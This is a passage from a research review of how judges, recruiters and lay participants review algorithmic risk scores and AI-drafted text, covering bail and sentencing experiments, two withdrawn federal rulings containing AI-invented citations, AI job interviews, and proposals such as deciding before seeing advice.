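The best-known experiment is Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. The tool used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, but not race or gender. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the PSA and COMPAS.

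The participants were 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants, which did include race and gender, and estimated in steps of 10 percentage points how likely each was to miss court or be arrested. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the tool's estimate. The bonus for each answer depended on

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if he does not. For false positives, the researchers counted predictions of at least 50% for defendants who caused no trouble.

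| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants did better with the tool than without it, but they would have done even better by copying its estimates. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no clear relationship to how accurate it was on the defendants they saw, and more confident participants made worse predictions.

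Green and Chen then measured the tool's influence with a ratio similar to weight on advice. They divided the difference between the average estimates of participants with and without the tool by the difference between the tool's estimate and the unaided average. When the tool's estimate was lower than the unaided average, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When the tool's estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so participants followed higher estimates more closely when the defendant was black.

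The difference in influence was about 26%, but it changed the estimates only slightly. Where the tool pushed estimates up, it added 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirteen. Counting every prediction separately makes the evidence look much stronger, but it treats 25 answers from one person as if they came from 25 people.

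Participants with the tool matched its estimate in 40.8% of cases for both races. They went higher than the tool for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones, and lower for 29.2% and 37.2%. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the analysis included the rest of the profile. Participants went higher for people with violent charges, longer criminal records or missed hearings, although the tool had already counted these facts. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so counting the record twice raised their estimates more and could produce the same gap even if a reviewer ignored race.

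The unequal effect appeared where the tool's risk estimate was higher than the unaided one, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review is not quite right to describe it as an effect on high-risk defendants. It could include a defendant whose risk the tool put at 20% and unaided participants put at 10%. The tool reduced false positives for both races, by about the same share of the possible improvement. Even so, participants who had the tool wrongly predicted trouble for 18.3% of harmless black defendants and 9% of harmless white ones.

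Later experiments with lay people give mixed support. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) cites an earlier study in which participants rated black defendants as riskier than the tool did, and white defendants as less risky, no matter how the researchers presented the advice. But in the paper's own experiment, which used a similar task, the gap in error rates between the races was largest for the tool alone and smaller for people who received advice only in selected cases. Those people made fewer false positives and more false negatives about black defendants than the tool did.

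Judges know more about defendants than Mechanical Turk workers do and may be less willing to take advice. They also see the defendant's name and face, which could make race influence them more than a word in a written profile would. The Dane County trial, with a real judge, found no clear effect on racial differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that a 2024 systematic review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, though Lawson and colleagues noted a shortage of good studies.

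### Advice that matches a stereotype

People might also rely selectively on advice from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared algorithmic and expert advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, 904 lay participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The effect was similar for both kinds of advice, so the software does not seem to have caused the bias.

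The study's third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, and the pattern did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to pursue parents for supposed childcare benefit fraud. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because there was no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may instead be more careful than lay people, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

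The American résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), also with lay people, does not support the pattern either. In its exploratory analysis, participants who called the recommendations unimportant showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps advice that matches a stereotype has less effect when people are already inclined to choose that way.

### Judges sentencing a poor or an affluent defendant

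The strongest experimental evidence of bias among professionals concerns wealth. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written case about a drug offence that could lead to either probation or incarceration. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included information from a risk assessment.

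Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the article, gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient to the poor defendant without the risk information and more lenient to the affluent one with it. The average incarceration rate for the two defendants was almost the same, at 52.7% without the information and 52.8% with it, so a court that checked only its overall rate would conclude that the tool had no effect.

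If about 85 judges read each version, chance alone would produce a change as large as either row's roughly one time in 20, but a reversal as large as the one in the table about one time in 200. The reversal is therefore the more reliable finding, though the researchers did not predict it. They had tentatively expected judges to treat the two defendants differently, with the difference staying the same whether or not judges saw the risk information.

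Their explanation is that poverty affects two parts of a sentencing decision in opposite directions. A judge who thinks about blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse for the crime, while a judge who thinks about future offending may see it as a reason to expect more crime. On this account, the risk information drew judges' attention to future offending. They may have read the same score as more alarming for one man than for the other, rather than simply following it for one and rejecting it for the other.

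Other work is compatible with this account. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) argues that risk tools can lead people to give risk more weight than other aims, so better predictions need not lead to better decisions. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the sentencing tool advised towards young and employed people, but gave black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied. These data show that judges treated people with the same advice differently, but not that the advice caused the difference.

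Skeem and colleagues warn that their experiment may overestimate the effect, because they chose a case that gave judges wide discretion, and judges in a courtroom have much more information and meet the people involved. The result might also differ for other offences or for lower-risk defendants. Later reviews have mostly examined race rather than wealth, so the finding still depends largely on one hypothetical drug case.

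### Why Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more

In real bail decisions, Kentucky judges overrode the advice for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, according to a 2019 finding reported by The Intercept (2020). Albright, whose work on the effect of the state's 2011 recommendation appears above, first examined race in a 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, cites that paper and argues for more research, better training for judges and perhaps a new algorithm.

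A March 2024 version of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines about 142,000 cases. Before the recommendation, white and black defendants received bail without a money condition at similar rates, 31% and 30%. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. The difference remained when Albright compared people with identical risk scores. Judges could not make such a fine comparison, because they heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

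The tool accounts for part of the overall gap. Black defendants scored higher on average, mainly because they had missed more hearings and had more prior felony and violent convictions, so fewer of them qualified for the lenient recommendation. If judges had always followed the tool's recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

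Albright found that the gap between the races came mostly from differences between judges. Judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and the black share of defendants ranges from under 5% in more than half of Kentucky's counties to over 30% in a few. When her analysis allowed each judge to respond to the policy in their own way, the gap shrank by three-quarters, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Individual judges following the advice for white defendants and ignoring it for black ones therefore explained at most a small part of the gap.

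A racial gap can arise even if no judge treats the races differently, because judges may follow the policy at different rates. Suppose one judge sees 950 white and 50 black defendants, and raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 points for both races. Another sees 600 white and 400 black defendants, and raises it by 5 points for both. Across the two courts, the rate rises by about 14 points for white defendants and 7 for black defendants. An audit of either judge alone would find no discrimination, and training each judge to treat the races alike would not close the gap. It would close if the second judge followed the policy as often as the first.

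It is unclear why judges in some places responded less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that official advice may give them less protection from criticism in more racially mixed places. The average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for each extra 10 points in the black share of a judge's defendants. This relationship stayed about as large when she accounted for judges' experience, race, gender and elections, and for local crime. But it lost statistical significance once she included whether the county was rural, so the data can't clearly separate the effect of racial composition from other differences between urban and rural counties.

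The racial result is still part of the evidence, but Albright now gives it less prominence. The abstract, introduction and conclusion of the April 2025 version omit it and focus on the recommendation's overall effect. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same policy supports the main explanation. She found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient, and she found no change in racial disparities after allowing for differences between courts.

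### Fair rankings and employers' preferences

In hiring, a developer can try to offset bias by reordering the candidates. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this in an online experiment where lay participants acted as employers and chose people for jobs using profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. Some participants saw a ranking designed to give the under-represented gender a more balanced share of the top places.

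The balanced ranking generally led participants to choose more women where women were under-represented. It helped less for jobs where participants persistently preferred men, such as helping people move house. It also worked better when the women's profiles were similar to those of the men they competed with.

A ranking can change which candidates an employer sees without changing the employer's preferences. Suppose the top ten includes three women, and a new ranking raises this to five. If employers choose from the ten without regard to gender, the chance that they pick a woman rises from 30% to 50%. If each man is four times as likely to be chosen as each woman, it rises only from about 10% to 20%. The same new ranking therefore gains women about half as many jobs when employers favour men.

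The newer studies of professionals do not repeat this test. Jobindex did not try a rebalanced list, and its recruiters could not see candidates' gender. The recruiters contacted a more even mix of women and men than Jobindex's ranker suggested, so they do not seem to have shared the strong preference for men that weakened the ranking in the experiment.

### When a score narrows the gap

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found the opposite in field experiments on hiring in the technology industry. Evaluators with a background in technology assessed real applicants, and seeing the applicants' AI scores closed the gap between the evaluators' ratings of women and men.

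One possible reason is that the evaluators had doubted women's ability because they knew little about each applicant, and the score gave them better information. The second row of the table at the start of this section shows how a mistaken belief about a group counts for less if the evaluator gives everyone's score the same weight. This fits Gillis and colleagues' theory that information about a group can correct a reviewer who misjudges it. But the evaluators may instead have anchored on the score, moving their ratings towards whatever number they saw. Either explanation could account for the closing gap, but under the second, a score that favoured men would have widened it.

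Avery and colleagues calculated that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it reduced gender diversity compared with using no AI. The calculation covers the recruitment process they studied, where the AI also made women more likely to complete their applications, so a less biased tool could still reduce diversity at another employer.

The 2025 experiment with professionals in Italy and Germany partly supports this. A fair tool again moved the professionals' choices towards equal treatment, although they had favoured women to begin with.

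## Judges and recruiters reviewing text written or summarised by AI

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can give a reviewer a page of text instead of a score. A judge may receive a draft order or a summary of a case file, and a recruiter may receive a report on a job interview. Most controlled research on reviewers concerns scores and recommendations, so it is a limited guide to how well they check text. The best-documented cases in American courts are two federal rulings that judges withdrew in 2025. Evidence from hiring is stronger because researchers have run field experiments with AI interviewers.

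### Why text is harder to check

A bail commissioner can check a PSA score against the facts in the report in a few minutes, and she has a single recommendation to follow or override. Researchers who tested a language model on Dane County's bail cases also asked it for one choice per defendant, so they could count its errors the same way as the judge's.

A draft order may make dozens of separate claims about who the parties are, what the evidence shows and what earlier courts decided. Suppose a draft contains 40 quotations and citations, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that the draft contains at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Even a reviewer who spots every error in the claims she checks will often miss one elsewhere:

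| Share of claims checked | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Half | 33% |
| Nine in ten | 8% |

Errors probably cluster, since a text that contains one invented case may well contain others. Finding one error is therefore a good reason to check everything else in the text.

A judge may notice when a risk score contradicts the file, but an invented legal citation looks much like a real one. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects examples of invented material in court documents, explains why in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal citations follow a fixed format, so a model can easily produce a convincing false one, and the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it up.

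Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. If a summary of a police affidavit omits a threat to a witness, the judge can check every sentence of the summary against the affidavit and find nothing false. She will notice the gap only if she reads the whole affidavit, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. If she relies on the summary alone, she makes an omission error, as the students in the flight simulator did.

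The usual measures of reliance don't work well for text either. One judge may rewrite half of a draft but leave a false quotation in place, while another signs a sound draft unchanged. Counting edits would make the first judge look more careful. The override formula also suits text poorly, because it needs a single recommendation that is either right or wrong.

### Two rulings with invented material

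On 30 June 2025 the federal court in New Jersey published an opinion by Judge Julien Neals in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court to point out errors in it, which Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It also contained misquotations of earlier decisions and described other courts as having denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. These mistakes concerned the question before the court, since CorMedix had filed a motion to dismiss. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote and denied the motion in a new opinion in August.

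In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without disclosing it. Both the judge's policy and the school's prohibited this use. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks, but an early version had reached the public docket without that review.

Judge Henry Wingate's Mississippi order temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, summarises an appeals court's later description of the order's errors. The order of 20 July 2025 named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, relied on declarations from four people who did not appear in the record, and quoted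 four phrases that were not in the law. The state's lawyers objected two days later, and the court replaced the order the next day.

Wingate (2025) gave an explanation much like Neals's. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public information on the docket, and that the court had published an early draft before it had gone through the standard review. The two judges' letters are dated a day apart and share several sentences almost word for word, so they are not fully independent accounts.

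Neither judge wrote whether he had read the draft before publication. If he hadn't, the case shows what happens when nobody reviews AI text, not how well a judge would have reviewed it. If he had, he missed errors that the parties' lawyers found. In the New Jersey case, the intern had told nobody about the software, a problem that risk scores do not usually create, so a judge who trusted the draft would have been trusting an intern's research. Automation bias might explain why the intern accepted ChatGPT's output, but not why the judge accepted the intern's draft.

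### The corrected order was wrong too

The missed review, which Wingate blamed for the Mississippi errors, does not explain the error in the replacement order. His chambers issued that order after the state had listed mistakes in the original, yet it still cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Robinson, the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. The citation was still in the order when Wingate made the order part of a longer-lasting injunction in August. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, includes an extract from the opinion of the court that heard the appeal, which indicates that the problem came to light in that court only at oral argument.

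Chambers apparently corrected the errors others had pointed out without checking the remaining citations. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake, according to the Straits Times article. After his clerk found invented quotations in a first draft, he asked Claude, another chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

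The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi, cancelled Wingate's injunction on 22 October 2026 and ordered the district court to assign another judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Two of the three judges signed the full opinion, and the third joined only the last paragraph, which contained the order. The two judges also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedents, so the invented material was not the only reason for the result.

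Wingate had maintained that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning, but the panel disagreed. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's remark that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Wingate's letter covers only the July order, so it does not show whether AI contributed to the reasoning in the August injunction, and a reader can't tell from the injunction itself. By contrast, when a judge uses a risk score, the record shows the tool's advice separately from the judge's decision.

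### What the judges and the judiciary changed

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must give the reviewer a printout of each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database. This should catch invented cases like the Fourth Circuit citation, because staff cannot print a case that does not exist. A clerk would still have to read the printout to notice that a court had granted a motion the draft said it denied, and check the case record to notice that a witness did not exist.

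Neals had told staff in person about his ban on generative AI in legal research and drafting, and he then put it in writing. A written rule is clearer, but the intern had already broken two policies, and a ban does not help a reviewer recognise text that breaks it. Neals also reported that he had strengthened his review process but did not describe how. Both judges use citation-checking software that contains AI, and both wrote that their clerks verify its results.

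The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that a task force it had set up earlier that year had issued interim guidance on 31 July, eight days after the two judges withdrew or replaced their rulings. The guidance recommends that staff independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of it, and it warns against handing core functions such as deciding cases to AI. Grassley replied in a speech, reproduced in part in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that judges could no more blame a clerk than a lawyer could blame a paralegal.

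### How little the known cases reveal about judges

The withdrawn rulings can't show how often judges miss errors in AI text, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted drafts passed through these chambers or how many mistakes the clerks caught. The Administrative Office wrote that AI had become more common in legal work but gave no figure for judges. It also wrote that it did not systematically track, at the national level, cases in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in lawyers' filings.

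The errors that become public also tend to be ones that a party's lawyer can easily spot. In both federal cases, lawyers for the defendants noticed false statements about their own clients or their own state's law. A misleading summary of a long record would be harder to spot, and a party without a lawyer might not know how to check a citation. Charlotin's database held about 1,600 examples from 35 countries when the Straits Times article appeared, but he relies on volunteers to report them, and the article concerns filings by lawyers and litigants. Both judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them, which is reasonable for litigants but makes the mistakes harder to study.

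Some judges use AI themselves. Dechert reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator he had done research with ChatGPT, and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. A judge who works this way is the only reviewer of the text he requested, unless someone else reads the order before he signs it.

In a controlled test, researchers could give judges the same draft order with a known number of planted errors, such as a false quotation, a misreported outcome and an omitted fact. They would tell some judges that a clerk wrote the draft and others that AI did, and give some the source documents as well. They could then count how many errors of each kind the judges found and check whether the reported author made a difference. The clerk group is needed for comparison because judges also miss errors in text written by people.

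### Recruiters judging interviews they did not hold

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI voice agents comes closer to such a comparison because it assigned interviewers at random. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the applicants sought entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines through 48 postings handled by the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for random assignment. The main results compare AI and human interviews across the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one or the other, leaving out applicants who could choose.

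Besides the 12% rise in job offers, AI interviews led to 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, according to the researchers' 2025 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes. These are increases among all applicants. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people whom human recruiters interview, 100 get offers, 60 start and 40 are still there after 30 days. The increases would then produce these numbers:

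| Of 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a job | 100 | 112 |
| Started work | 60 | 71 |
| Still employed after 30 days | 40 | 47 |

About two-thirds of those who started would still be there after thirty days in either case. So the extra people hired after AI interviews seem to have stayed about as often as the others. This is evidence against the idea that fluent AI interviews persuaded recruiters to hire worse candidates. But thirty days is a short test, because the median worker in Hoffman's study of similar jobs stayed more than three times as long.

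Jabarian and Henkel found that when AI conducted the interviews, recruiters scored them higher but gave more weight to the standardised test when deciding whom to hire. Because applicants were assigned at random, the higher scores must come from the interviews or from how recruiters marked them. The AI may have drawn better answers out of applicants, or recruiters may have been more generous about conversations they had not taken part in. The greater weight on the test suggests that recruiters were somewhat cautious about the interviews, though they may have found the interview scores less useful for telling applicants apart.

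eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* adds that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them. A recruiter who holds an interview has already heard the answers, so part of the extra time may be catching up. It is some evidence against rubber-stamping, but it does not show whether recruiters noticed when the record was wrong.

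Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments on a recruitment platform. In one, they kept the pool of candidates the same and randomly chose whether recruiters saw a report on each candidate's AI interview. In the other, they made the AI interview a requirement in live hiring. Shortlisted candidates then had a final interview with a person who did not know how they had been shortlisted. Candidates whom recruiters had shortlisted using the AI information passed more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other.

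Both estimates are imprecise. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 17.5 points about one time in 25, and one as large as the 20 points about one time in 11. Three-quarters of the candidates invited to an AI interview did not complete it, and the researchers think completion depended more on motivation to find a job than on ability. Dropouts cannot explain the difference in the experiment with a fixed pool, though, so the report itself probably helped recruiters choose.

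A report can help on average and still contain errors that recruiters accept. If it credits a candidate with experience she lacks, the final interviewer may find out. If it leaves out experience she has and the recruiter rejects her, nobody interviews her again and the mistake stays hidden. This is another form of the selective labels problem. To measure such mistakes, researchers would have to plant errors in some reports, or send some rejected candidates to the final interview as Cowgill's experiment did.

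Employers may have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer corrects nothing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. A review can reassure applicants without changing the decision. Applicants also can't easily judge the quality of the review, because they will rarely see the report that the recruiter read, whereas the lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi could compare the rulings with the record.

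## Attempts to improve human review

Courts and employers usually want human review to improve decisions, not only to reassure applicants, which even a poor review can do. Researchers have proposed several ways to help reviewers improve decisions, but most of their experiments used lay people, and few of the measures have been properly tested with judges or recruiters.

### What people and software achieve together

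Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

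People with AI performed better than people working alone (effect size g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But people with AI performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). For decisions between fixed options, such as cash bail or a signature bond, g was −0.27. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, as in courts and hiring.

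The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

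These findings suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer's value depends on their skill at the task. The Dane County judge's decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct less well than their tool. The choice of baseline also matters. Where the law requires a person to decide, comparing a judge who uses the tool with an unaided judge is more useful than comparing that judge with the tool alone.

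*Confirmation bias* (2025) challenges this result, pointing out that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the others slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment gave feedback to only some participants, so something else about these tasks may explain the difference.

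Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their review on 26 October 2026 with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage. The update covers generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it applies more to a judge reviewing an AI-drafted order than to one using a risk score.

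### Explaining the recommendation

Reviewers who can see why a tool recommends something may notice when the reason makes no sense. Many experiments seemed to support this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so any feature that made people copy it more would have raised their accuracy.

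The researchers therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either a highlighted phrase for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

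For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time, or 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so on beer reviews and law questions they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

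Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The *AutoAnalysis* update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. This was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and it doesn't show whether explanations helped people reject bad advice. Berger and colleagues found that, in the older studies, explanations were associated with losses when people had no feedback (g = −0.31) and with gains when they did (g = 0.30). The estimated gain is based on 24 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero.

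The professionals in Italy and Germany saw a grade for each detail about an applicant, which is a kind of explanation, and they followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. Everyone with a tool saw the grades, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. Explanations also take time to read, and thirty seconds of reading would take up between 7% and 17% of a Dane County bail hearing.

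### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who see a score first may look for facts that fit it. If they must record their own decision before seeing the score, they have to study the case, and the score then serves as a second opinion.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared this with other designs. They asked 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and another 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases in one of six versions of the task:

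| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No tool | The case only |
| Plain score | The case and the tool's estimate |
| Pre-filled answer | The same, with the tool's estimate already selected |
| Deciding first | The case, then the estimate after their first answer, which they could change |
| Explanation | The estimate and the facts that raised or lowered it |
| Feedback | The estimate, then the true outcome after each answer |

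For both bail and loans, predictions were most accurate when participants made their own before seeing the tool's. Every version with the tool, except the one with feedback, was reliably better than having no tool, but participants still did worse on average than the tool alone. Under every version, they could not tell how accurate they or the tool had been and did not rely on it more when it was more accurate, so they lacked the judgment needed to override it well. They also responded to the tool differently for black and white defendants.

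The participants in these studies were lay people, not judges or recruiters. To use this design in court, a commissioner would have to announce or record a provisional decision while the lawyers waited, then look at the report and decide again. Recruiters could use it more easily, because an employer can hide a candidate's score until the recruiter has rated the CV. It would not help candidates the ranker leaves off its list, because the recruiter never opens their CVs.

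Requiring reviewers to record a decision before they see the AI's score creates a new risk that they will stick to their first answer. People already tend to give good advice too little weight, and a judge who has just committed to cash bail may find it harder to accept a recommendation for release. A hurried reviewer could also enter any answer to make the score appear, which would make the court's record of first decisions useless.

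### Showing how sure the tool is

A reviewer can use a tool's confidence to decide where to look for mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks with reviews, the AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews, and 7 of those errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

The AI was right on 18 of its 25 unsure recommendations. A participant who rejected all 25 would have corrected 7 errors and introduced 18, lowering accuracy from 84% to 62%. Confidence scores show which cases deserve more time, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. The scores must also match how often the AI is right. The raw scores did not, so the researchers had to correct them first.

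Every participant who had access to the AI also saw its confidence, so the experiment does not show how much displaying the confidence contributed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of showing confidence across the experiments it covered.

The closest test with professionals is the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, although the officers never saw a measure of uncertainty. The two models in the experiment often gave the same applicant different scores, which were about two points out of 10 apart on average. This disagreement is a form of uncertainty, because an applicant with a 5 might as easily have had a 7. Among applicants whose scores differed, about 4.4% were admitted when the officer saw the higher score and 4.0% when the officer saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

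The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But there were so few places that one point would increase admissions by a quarter, so the experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to applicants. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or sensibly ignored small differences in it. In either case, a warning about uncertainty would add little. It might matter more in Dane County, where the difference between a 4 and a 5 changed the recommendation.

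A reviewer can read a predicted range in seconds, but can then choose any value within it. If a tool predicts that two applicants will each score between 60 and 80 on a test, a recruiter who expects men to do better can think of the man as an 80 and the woman as a 60, since both scores are within the predicted range.

### Training and feedback

Training takes reviewers away from work for hours, rather than adding minutes to each case. It could teach them how a tool works, when it fails, or which other facts predict the outcome. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most useful facts outside the tool, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail, because the best-performing judges reported doing this. They did not test the idea. They cite a study by Satopää and colleagues of a large forecasting tournament, where the measures that improved forecasts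 worked mainly by making them less erratic. The weaker judges' decisions also seemed erratic, which is a reason to try training them.

Experience alone does not seem to stop reviewers from following wrong AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong advice about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the American résumé experiment, taking an implicit association test first had no significant effect on how people responded to biased advice.

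Feedback is the form of training with the most conflicting evidence. Berger and colleagues associate it with better results, but in Green and Chen's bail task, people who had both the tool and feedback did no better than people with neither. The kind of task may explain the conflict. When people identify birds, being told the correct answer shows them whether they were wrong. But a defendant whose risk was correctly estimated at 30% may still be arrested, and a reviewer who raises her next estimate because of that arrest will do worse. Berger and colleagues also warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

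Feedback on bail decisions is noisy and delayed, and it covers only released defendants, a problem known as selective labels. A judge who learned the result of each case would see which releases went wrong but not which detentions were unnecessary, and could become stricter without becoming more accurate. A yearly summary would be safer. It could show, for example, that 12% of the last 300 people a judge released with a low risk score missed court.

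### Asking for reasons

A court can require judges to write down why they depart from a recommendation, which makes them think before overriding it and leaves a record. This would take little time. Dane County's assessors produced 15 to 30 reports a day, and the judge in the trial went against about a quarter of the recommendations. If each reason took two minutes to write, writing them would take roughly 8 to 15 minutes a day.

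When reviewers must give a reason only for overriding the tool, following it becomes the easier choice. Green and Chen note that some courts already treat the score as the default and make judges justify departures. They tested pre-filling the answer with the tool's score, without requiring people to justify changes, and found it less effective than having people decide before seeing the score.

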